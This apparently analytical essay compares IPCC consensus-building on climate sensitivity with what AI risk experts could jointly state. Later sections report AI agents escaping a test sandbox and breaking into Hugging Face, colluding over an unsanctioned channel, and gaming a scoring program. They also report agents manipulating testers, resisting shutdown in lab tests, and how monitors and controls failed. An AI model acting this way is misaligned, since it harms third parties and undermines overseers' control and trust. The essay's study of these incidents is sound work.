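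Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that readers remember the numbers in a prominent table and ignore the qualifications around them. People were often quoting 59 cm as the maximum without any caveat. Solomon and colleagues were right that the IPCC had disclosed the omission, but the critics had a good point about how people would read the table. The IPCC had added up the parts it could model and printed the total where readers expected a forecast.

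*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses IPCC documents and interviews with people involved to explain why the West Antarctic estimate disappeared. In 2001 the IPCC had judged the ice sheet stable until 2100 and given a very uncertain figure for how fast it might break up in the longer term. In 2007 the physical science group gave no figure for either period. The IPCC authors said this was mainly because new observations had discredited the models, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that new writing teams and a new chapter structure had also made it harder to agree on an estimate.

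Other IPCC authors had given numbers in similar circumstances. In the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the group on impacts acknowledged that there was "no generally agreed basis for projection", particularly for West Antarctica. It still said, with medium confidence, that partial melting of the ice sheets in Greenland and perhaps West Antarctica could raise sea level by 4 to 6 m or more over centuries to millennia. For climate sensitivity, the physical scientists themselves had shown a wide spread of conflicting estimates.

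None of the people interviewed mentioned any pressure to reach a consensus, which counts against the idea that the IPCC forced its authors to agree on a low number. The problem seems to have been that the physical science group left the number out when they could not agree. Judith Curry, an American climate scientist and frequent critic of the IPCC, reached a similar view in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012). She found no misconduct, and blamed overconfidence in the 2001 report and a failure in 2007 to explain what had changed. She said she would rather have seen every plausible scenario, including rough calculations.

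### Whether climate scientists lean towards caution

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) saw the ice sheet case as part of a wider pattern, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they are more comfortable with an estimate that turns out too low than with one that looks alarmist. Hansen (2007) had described a similar habit as "scientific reticence" and warned that caution could be dangerous if it helped to lock in a disaster. Oppenheimer and colleagues found a precedent in research on the ozone layer. Most researchers had discounted certain chemical reactions, and assessments had played down what was missing from the models. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and those reactions turned out to be the cause.

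These examples are good evidence that the bias exists but poor evidence of its strength, because the researchers chose cases instead of checking every IPCC projection. Brysse and colleagues acknowledged that the IPCC had sometimes predicted too much change, though less often. Climate sensitivity doesn't fit the pattern very well. The lower end of the old range turned out to be too low, but newer evidence has also lowered the upper end.

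Later IPCC reports dealt with much of the criticism. In 2013 the physical science group included faster ice flow in its sea level projections and said that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add up to several tenths of a metre this century. In 2021 it gave a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 m by 2100 under very high emissions, and added that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out. It had low confidence in the second figure, which drew partly on expert elicitation, one of the methods Oppenheimer and colleagues had recommended in 2007. An engineer planning a sea wall could now find the extreme case and its uncertainty in the summary.

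The long-term estimate left out in 2007 may have mattered more than the one for this century. In 2001 the IPCC had cited simple models in which surface melting would destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet only after more than 10 °C of warming, and had expected this to take at least a few millennia. *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties*, published in December 2025, found that the ice sheet collapsed in every simulation with very high emissions, and that this could happen by 2300 and was likely by 2500. The study used an emissions path that many researchers now consider improbable, and its models may still lack important processes. But it shows that scientists can be much surer about the next thousand years than about the next 80, so disagreement about the short-term estimate is not a good reason to leave out the long-term one.

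### Disagreement behind a joint statement

The philosopher John Beatty has raised another problem that would remain even if a consensus number were accurate. Members of a group can agree to let a statement stand as their joint position while privately believing different things. In a 2006 paper, he described a committee that had to decide the maximum acceptable radiation dose. Its members had to weigh the authority they would gain by speaking with one voice against the value of reporting how far they disagreed. Outsiders who see only the statement can't tell how many members believe it or how strongly.

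In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme sets out this objection, which Beatty developed with Alfred Moore, and describes some possible remedies. Experts could vote or give their individual probabilities through elicitation. The IPCC could also encourage minority reports, which its rules allow but which are rare. Supporters of these ideas point out that courts and parliaments have authority without being unanimous. A minority report can also make the majority view more credible by showing that the dissenters had a fair hearing.

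Van der Sluijs, van Est and Riphagen (2010), in *Beyond consensus*, argued that hiding disagreement had also damaged the politics of climate change. They found that the IPCC's summaries did not show where scientists disagreed, though its chapters describe these disputes. Their case study was the Netherlands, where members of parliament from across the political spectrum had asked about scientific uncertainty over 20 years. Governments consistently replied that uncertainties existed but that policy rested on the IPCC's reports and the precautionary principle. This kept most parties in agreement on climate policy for a long time. But although the approach was intended to keep politics out of climate science, it drew politics in by making attacks on the science the most effective way to oppose the policy.

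Van der Sluijs and colleagues preferred more openness about ignorance and dissent, but conceded that this could distract people from what scientists agree on. Their own examples illustrate the danger, because they listed the relative roles of humans and the sun in recent warming beside the question of whether climate sensitivity is constant over time. Whether sensitivity is constant was a real scientific problem, but attribution studies had largely settled the roles of humans and the sun by 2010. Treating the two as similar disputes would have misinformed a politician about both.

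Hulme cites a test by the philosopher Boaz Miller that could help separate such cases. Miller thinks a consensus is a sign of knowledge if the experts share standards of evidence and come from varied social backgrounds, and if different lines of evidence appear to agree. The lines of evidence for the human cause of warming do agree, but in 2013 those for the best estimate of climate sensitivity did not. The IPCC disclosed in its footnote that disagreement about one number, without suggesting that scientists disagreed about the cause.

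### Whether consensus messages change minds

Pearce and colleagues doubt that publicising agreement on the human cause of warming does much for climate policy. Their example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-destroying chemicals. They point out that expectations for the treaty were low despite claims that scientists agreed on long-term ozone loss. The unexpected discovery of the ozone hole changed this, as did a reversal by large chemical companies and the European Community. Peter Haas and others, by contrast, have described the treaty as a success for scientific consensus. Governments can also act without accepting the consensus on warming. As governor of Texas, Rick Perry rejected it but promoted wind power so successfully that the state became the country's largest producer.

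Psychologists who study consensus messages are more hopeful. In a 2015 experiment with about 1,100 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists accept that humans are causing global warming. Those participants raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and this change was associated with small increases in their own acceptance of the human cause, their worry and their support for action. The researchers called perceived agreement a "gateway belief" because changing it seemed to lead to the other changes.

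Dan Kahan, whose work Pearce and colleagues cite, objected that the consensus message had been public for years without closing the gap between what scientists thought and what people believed scientists thought. He also found that more scientific knowledge can deepen the divide between political groups.

In 2024 Bojana Večkalov and colleagues reported the largest test so far, an experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries, and the results support part of each argument. The message considerably improved people's estimates of scientific agreement and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no difference. Telling people about the consensus is therefore useful for correcting a factual mistake, but there is little reason to expect it to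 lead to new policy.

Correcting the mistake may still matter where someone is trying to spread it. In a 2002 memo, the Republican strategist Frank Luntz advised his party to keep emphasising the lack of scientific certainty about global warming. He thought voters would change their minds if they came to believe scientists had settled the question.

### How opponents used the range

As the evidence that humans were causing warming grew stronger, many critics shifted to questioning how much warming there would be. Making Science Public's *Just one number*, a 2013 post on a research blog, observed that most climate sceptics accept the greenhouse effect, and that sensitivity explains how they can still doubt that warming will be severe. This position can be reasonable, because the case for cutting emissions quickly would be weaker if sensitivity were 1.5 °C. It becomes misleading when someone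 presents the lowest value in the range as the most likely, or treats doubt about the amount of warming as doubt about its cause.

The IPCC gave no best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2013. It was being open about a disagreement, as its academic critics wanted, but its political critics treated this as a cover-up. Marcel Crok, a Dutch writer, accused it of "hiding good news from policy makers", assuming that a new best estimate would have been lower. The blogger Andrew Montford called the omission disreputable. The following year, as Making Science Public's *What does climate sensitivity mean?* (2014) reported, Crok and Nicholas Lewis wrote a report called *Oversensitive* for the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that opposes much of climate policy.

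Politicians who supported action were sometimes uncomfortable with uncertainty too. Before the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the Danish prime minister asked scientists for fixed targets and "not too many considerations on uncertainty and risk". Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* argues that the climate movement made the same mistake, moving from explaining uncertainty to denying it. Denying it was unnecessary, because uncertainty is a reason to cut emissions. If the best estimate is 3 °C, the true value could be 1.5 °C or 4.5 °C. Damage probably grows faster than temperature, so the higher value would add more harm than the lower value would avoid. An opponent who quotes only the 1.5 °C end leaves out the upper half of the range, which matters most for the decision.

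### The US dispute of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, picked five researchers known for challenging mainstream climate assessments to write a report for his department. They were John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick, Roy Spencer and Judith Curry. The department released their report on 29 July, the same day the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to withdraw its 2009 "endangerment finding", the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding was the legal basis for limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles, and the EPA cited the new report to support the withdrawal.

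The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but much of their argument was about how much. In their executive summary, they wrote that climate models gave little guidance because their sensitivities ranged from 1.8 to 5.7 °C, and that methods based on data gave a lower and narrower range. But the IPCC's 2021 range was already much narrower than the models' range, because it did not rest on their raw spread. The authors also questioned how much of the recent warming humans had caused, suggesting that the sun might have contributed more than scientists had thought.

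Their report resembled the minority reports that critics of consensus had called for, except that there was no majority report and a politician had chosen the dissenters. On 2 September, more than 85 scientists gave the majority view in a review of over 400 pages, which found that the five authors had cited studies selectively and misrepresented some of them. Andrew Dessler, one of the review's organisers, also thinks the Charney group greatly understated its uncertainty about sensitivity. That criticism does not contradict his defence of the finding about what causes warming.

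The National Academies published their own assessment on 17 September. They concluded that the EPA's 2009 finding had been accurate, that the evidence for it had since strengthened, and that the harm from human-caused greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. They did not need a precise value for sensitivity, because much of the evidence concerned changes that had already happened.

Wright had disbanded his group by then, after environmental organisations sued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires balanced membership and open meetings. The EPA still withdrew the endangerment finding on 12 February and repealed the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It now argued mainly that the Clean Air Act did not give it the power to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change, and it said it was not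 relying on the five researchers' report. Health and environmental groups challenged the decision in court within days.

Scientific agreement did not save the regulations, as Pearce and colleagues might have predicted. It may have affected how the government removed them, since the EPA began with both a scientific and a legal argument and finished with only the legal one. But the agency may have preferred the legal argument anyway, because if the courts accept it, a later administration could not restore the rules just by citing better evidence.

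On 7 January 2026 President Trump had also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate treaty and the IPCC. American scientists can still write IPCC reports if other bodies nominate them, and a group of US universities began organising nominations in 2025. But unless the government returns, it will not take part when delegates approve the next summary line by line. The United States, which has emitted more carbon dioxide than any other country, would then not have formally agreed to the next range for climate sensitivity.

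## What AI risk experts could state as an agreed core

Scientists who disagree about climate sensitivity can still jointly defend the finding that humans have warmed the planet. AI experts would need a claim they could defend together despite their own disagreements, and the climate finding suggests four tests for choosing one.

An agreed core should be definite, so that everyone who accepts it accepts the same thing. The IPCC's 2021 estimate of human-caused warming meets this test because it gives a figure with a stated range, unlike the IPCC's 1995 reference to a "discernible" human influence. The evidence for the core should not depend on the quantity in dispute, just as fingerprinting does not require a value for climate sensitivity. People on all sides of the wider dispute should accept the core. Nicholas Lewis and James Hansen both accept that greenhouse gases have warmed the planet,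 although their estimates of sensitivity differ by a factor of two. The core should also matter for policy, which rules out agreed facts such as the stratosphere lying above the troposphere.

The disputed quantity is harder to name in AI than in climate science. Experts disagree about how capable AI systems will become, how soon, and how likely the result is to be a disaster. A claim belongs in the agreed core only if it would hold whichever of them is right. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, also sets a standard for the evidence by defining scientific consensus as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. By "rigorous" he means that the methods are transparent, replicable and sound. This standard is hard to meet in AI, where companies hold much of the evidence.

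The table shows how five candidate claims fare.

| Candidate claim | Definite? | Independent of the dispute? | Accepted on all sides? | Matters for policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents have taken actions their developers did not authorise | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| No available method reliably assures control of highly capable agents | Only with a stated failure rate | For existing agents | Largely | Yes |
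| Measured capabilities are rising fast | Yes | Yes | Largely | Depends on what the measurements mean |
| AI already aids serious misuse | In part | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| AI could cause human extinction | No | No | No | Yes |

### What two opposing camps agree on

In April 2025, two widely read texts gave opposite accounts of where AI is heading. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, describes progress accelerating sharply once AI systems automate AI research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect gradual change, as with electricity or the internet.

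That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements in their predictions about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was also there, drafted a list of shared views, and Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor rewrote it with him until they were satisfied. The result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, has 11 points and appeared in Asterisk in November 2025.

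The six authors agree that alignment, the problem of training AI systems to behave as people intend, is unsolved. They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and not give it the power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that current systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, that independent auditors should test the most advanced models, and that rapid capability gains made in secret would be dangerous.

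This is good evidence of agreement across camps, and stronger than a survey would give, because people with opposing public positions settled the wording together. But only six people took part, and they did not include other prominent sceptics such as Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus or Melanie Mitchell. The agreement is also mostly about the next few years. In a guide to their views in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a "middle ground" with *AI 2027*.

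Some of the shared points are conditional. All six authors accept that things would not be normal if someone built and deployed "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen. Agreement on what would follow if it did is useful, but it doesn't resolve the main disagreement.

The forecasts on the list may also become outdated. Between April and November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen pushed back their median dates for strong AGI by two to four years. The point about alignment didn't have to change, because it describes AI systems that already exist.

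### The agent incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents could attack target software it had given them. OpenAI meant each agent to work separately, without internet access. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents looking for ways to pass the test exploited weaknesses in OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

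Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had developed a way of cheating that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI found that this effort could not have raised their scores, because its own scoring program did not include the check the agents were trying to satisfy.

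A review by Anthropic, another leading developer, found similar break-outs during cybersecurity exercises as far back as April (Northeastern Global News, 2026). *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's Claude agents manipulating people during tests that the UK's AI Security Institute had permitted. The Institute for Security and Technology stresses that nobody had specifically authorised the actions in any of the cases it examined. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists later reports of agents attacking a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government health site. None of those attacks did significant damage.

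Forty experts reached what they call a broad consensus on the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They found accumulating evidence that AI agents already violate instructions, and no scientific guarantee that agents will follow them.

Sceptics have mostly disputed how the July incident was described, not whether it happened. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus pointed out that OpenAI had switched off guardrails that might have stopped the agents, and that the agents were trying to cheat on a test rather than pursuing a goal they had set themselves. He still called the incident a wake-up call and expected more like it. In Hindustan Times' *'Primarily a PR story'*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that OpenAI was using talk of danger to advertise its technology's power.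 But he accepted that language models had become good at finding security flaws and that someone could use this ability to break into systems, "as we see here".

Vocabulary has caused much of the argument. When a popular podcaster described the groups of agents as secret civilisations, the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that such language was dangerously misleading. *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) quotes his objection with approval. Yet Seth himself wrote that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things". Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Brussels university VUB, thinks the agents had no malicious intentions and were only improving their scores under a poor system for scoring and detection. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) rejects even the words "cheating" and "hacking". He thinks OpenAI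 had simply not restricted the agents properly.

An agreed statement could avoid most of these disputes by leaving out motives. Experts could say that agents took actions their developers did not authorise without deciding whether the agents meant to deceive anybody, or whether a program can mean anything at all. The word "authorise" needs some care, because OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, but Hugging Face was not the target it had set them. The weak barrier between the agents and the internet was a security failure, but it didn't mean that the agents were authorised to cross it.

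### How much was due to the model, and how much to the test

Once people accept that the incidents happened, they can ask what caused them. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published in AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, describes two opposing answers. AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, and so a fault in the models. Cybersecurity practitioners mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

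A lot of evidence counts against the test. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* notes that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safety refusals, so the test measured the most they could do, not their normal behaviour. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel were among these. OpenAI had also not given the agents a good way to stop.

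After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model compromises the systems around it. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the company added the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT.

The company's supervision also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the channel and reaching the internet, but the people who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand what this meant.

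The evidence against the model comes mainly from its training. In a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more and more often, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. OpenAI thinks the reinforcement may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the July test. Agents behaved differently even in the same environment, and some rejected the intrusion as unethical in their reasoning and took no part in it.

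The hundredfold reduction does not prove that the setup was 99 per cent to blame, because the same reasoning could assign 99 per cent of the blame to another cause as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents break out in 10 per cent of runs when a badly trained model works without safeguards, and that either adding safeguards or using a better-trained model would alone reduce this to 0.1 per cent. The missing safeguards would then account for 99 per cent of the break-outs, and the bad training for another 99 per cent. Fingerprinting can divide the observed warming into shares because the effects of different causes roughly add up, but in this example they multiply, so there is no single correct way to divide the blame.

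Climate scientists had a related difficulty separating the effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols, and they made their most confident statement about the combined human influence. For an AI incident, the equivalent is the whole system as the developer trained it, set it up and supervised it. The cause is clear at that level. According to the SANS article, no outside attacker was involved, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation. OpenAI chose both the training and the test, so it was responsible for both parts of the cause.

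Experts could therefore agree that an AI system did something its developer had not authorised while still disagreeing about whether the model or the setup mattered more. If the model's training is the main problem, better isolation may only postpone the next incident until agents are capable enough to get around it. If weak isolation is the main problem, companies can prevent many incidents with methods they already have. Kapoor and Narayanan think companies' extra money would currently do more good spent on controls than on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that OpenAI may have botched the test, but argues that playing down a misaligned AI misses the point.

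OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But the company is not a neutral judge. Hendrix (2026) reports in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* that many observers saw its first account as an attempt to shift blame from executives and engineers to the AI.

The balance may differ in other cases. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) explains that Anthropic blamed a faulty evaluation, in which it had told Claude there was no internet access while connecting it to the live internet. The fictional target also shared its name with a real website. A model that attacks a real site under those conditions may be doing what its instructions seem to require. But Tim Hua argued on the forum LessWrong that all three models involved had rationalised their actions. He urged Anthropic to test earlier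 versions of the models and examine their internal states before deciding what they had "believed". Anthropic's August account left open whether the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real.

METR has called for independent investigations. According to The Decoder, investigators would have to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

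### Whether anyone can assure control

The United Nations panel found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so a good result may not show how they would behave outside the test.

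The main dissent comes from security practitioners who, according to Kapoor and Narayanan, regard control as largely a solved problem that AI companies have ignored. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but they call the control of AI agents "not a solved problem" because more capable agents will need better methods. Marcus expects any guardrails to leak, as all have so far, and sees no guarantee that companies can prevent similar attacks.

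OpenAI's evidence fits both views. The company had monitors that checked a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used them on the July tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI made it after the attack, when its investigators knew what to look for.

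Stopping one known attack is much easier than assuring control. A safeguard that cut break-outs from one run in 100 to one in 10,000 would be a great improvement, but a company that carried out a million runs could still expect about 100 break-outs. An agreed claim would have to specify what failure rate counts as reliable, and for what kind of agent. Otherwise, a practitioner who thinks one in 10,000 is good enough and a researcher who thinks it far too high would appear to disagree about the evidence, when they disagree about the standard.

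The claim would also have to be limited to existing agents. *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, predicts that controls will fail as AI systems become superhuman, unless someone solves alignment first. The project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the idea that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace if companies and governments invest in it. Evidence about present agents cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends partly on how capable later agents become.

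A single proven method would make even the limited claim out of date. But until then, the claim supports policies that both camps already favour, including outside audits and keeping AI out of critical systems.

### Rising scores and criminal use

The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to a study that the United Nations panel cites. Over a year, that makes the tasks about 3.3 times as long at the slower rate and eight times as long at the faster one. Measured capabilities are rising quickly at either rate, and experts can state this without settling which rate is right or knowing when progress will stop.

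The word "measured" matters because the two camps disagree about how closely test scores track usefulness. In *Asterisk*, both agreed that AI systems might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks, the standard tests of AI performance, by 2027 or 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor think these tests are a poor guide to real work. A system that solves set programming problems better than any person may still be unable to replace a software engineer, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* camp agrees that there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller.

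The two camps are therefore like climate modellers who accept the same temperature record but disagree about how to extrapolate from it. The evidence both camps accept is still worth stating, but a government can't use it to work out how many jobs are at risk. The gap between them has narrowed on one capability, however. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, because they had given too little attention to how uneven its progress is.

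The measurements also have problems. The July attack happened during a capability test, and the agents were looking for a way to pass without doing the tasks as intended. If nobody notices such cheating, the score will overstate how well a model can do the tasks. It may also understate what the model can do in general, since breaking into another company's servers was harder than much of what the test was meant to measure.

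The United Nations panel states that there are documented cases of criminals using AI to help with cyberattacks, and that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are circulating more often. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

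These reports show that attackers use AI, but not how much harm it adds. Some of the attacks might have happened anyway, with more human labour. This distinction is similar to the one between detection and attribution in climate science. To attribute a rise in cybercrime to AI, researchers would have to estimate how much cybercrime there would have been without AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan treat cyberattacks as an urgent risk and think agents might soon make them widespread. They also argue that most criminals use fairly simple technology, and that making money from an attack is harder than breaking in. Better tools for breaking in might therefore increase crime less than one would expect. Thickstun adds that the skills that help an attacker find flaws also help a defender fix them. Hugging Face itself used an AI model to work out what had happened to it.

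None of these qualifications contradicts the claim that AI already helps attackers. "Serious misuse" is too vague for an agreed core, but experts could name documented kinds of misuse instead. Those would be enough to justify some policies, such as helping hospitals and small firms strengthen their defences, without an estimate of the total harm.

### Extinction is a different kind of claim

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the other signatories and notes that the leaders of Meta, where LeCun was then chief AI scientist, had not signed. In June 2023, LeCun and Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa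 Fe Institute, argued against Bengio in a public debate in Toronto that AI research does not pose an existential threat.

The organisers kept the statement short because, as they explained in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. It did that well, but it gave no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. A researcher who put the risk at 1 per cent and one who put it at 50 per cent could both sign it, so it was as vague as "discernible" had been in Madrid.

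A version that gave a probability would be definite, but the evidence for it would depend on things experts dispute. An 80,000 Hours article, for example, starts from the fact that agents have already attacked real organisations. It adds that a similar group of agents might have chosen a more critical target with weaker security, such as a hospital or bank, and that companies are training much more capable systems. It concludes that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. To reach that conclusion from the July attack, one has to assume that capabilities will keep rising, safeguards will not keep up, and people will be unable to contain the damage. An expert could accept that the attacks happened and still reject any of these assumptions.

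One of the people who investigated the July attack for METR and Redwood Research also sees it as evidence of greater danger ahead. Writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, the investigator called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Kapoor and Narayanan are more hopeful, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and because the public reaction was fierce. In their view, the warning will have come in time if companies now change how they work. They regard whether that happens as an open question and a test of their own theory.

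They also object to treating any loss of control as inherently catastrophic, and would rather identify particular risks and defend against each one. The AI Futures Project replies that it is a mistake to label some risks "speculative" and then give them lower priority. Its objection shows why experts should not ignore extinction just because claims about it fail these tests. The tests are meant to find claims that experts can state together. A possible catastrophe can deserve a great deal of attention even if experts cannot agree on how likely it is, as the disputed sea level estimates showed.

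The claim about agents resembles climate attribution because both concern events that left records. Investigators can read what the agents did, compare possible causes and rerun the test with one condition changed, which is how OpenAI found the hundredfold difference. Climate scientists do something similar when they compare simulations with and without greenhouse gases. This method doesn't require a forecast of how powerful AI will be in 2035. Human extinction has left no record to examine. In that respect it is even harder to study than climate sensitivity, since researchers can at least use past ice ages to study how strongly the climate responds.

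But the record of AI agent incidents is much poorer than the temperature record. Thermometers have covered much of the world for more than a century, and anyone can reanalyse the data. The known agent incidents come from a few months at a handful of companies, which control most of the transcripts. Nor can anyone calculate an incident rate from the reports, because they don't include the number of runs that ended normally. Anthropic found its April cases only by reviewing old evaluations, so other developers may have similar cases that nobody has looked for.

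## What AI risk experts disagree on, and whether it can be stated as a range

Climate scientists agreed on a range for climate sensitivity, though never on a single value. The obvious candidate for a similar range in AI is the probability of a catastrophe, because researchers have been asking experts to estimate it for years.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues gave predictions. One question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public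 Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. The median doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 per cent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers, a small shift in opinion can double the median. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, so a slightly smaller shift could have left the median at 5 per cent. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts invited replied. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now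 publish less.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events within a few years. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at about 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 per cent, excluding the seven people who answered zero.

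In a later study, published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group, all experts in the field, gave a median probability of 20 per cent to an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors of AI papers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% |
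| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors of AI papers | The same | 10% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | The same | 0.38% |
| Paired groups | Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Paired groups | Sceptics | The same | 0.12% |

The IPCC's very likely range for climate sensitivity, 2 to 5 °C, spans a factor of 2.5, while the medians of the two paired groups differ by a factor of almost 170. The comparison is a little unfair, because the institute chose people who disagreed, whereas the IPCC's range is a joint judgement. Nicholas Lewis and James Hansen are a better match for the two groups, but their best estimates of sensitivity differ by only a factor of two.

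The paired groups discussed their reasons at length, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Climate scientists who disagree about sensitivity can at least name measurements that would be strong evidence against one side.

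The groups agreed much more closely about the distant future. Asked about the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would severely harm humanity, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. That question covered a wider set of harms, including very low well-being, so the answers aren't directly comparable with those for 2100. But they suggest that much of the dispute is about how soon AI could become dangerous.

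### One distribution or two camps

A single range is misleading if experts fall into separate groups with few people in between. This is a mild form of the problem that led the IPCC to give no best estimate of climate sensitivity in 2013.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and found that their beliefs tended to fall into two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we could always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe was overblown. People who expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation were more likely to think that AI researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

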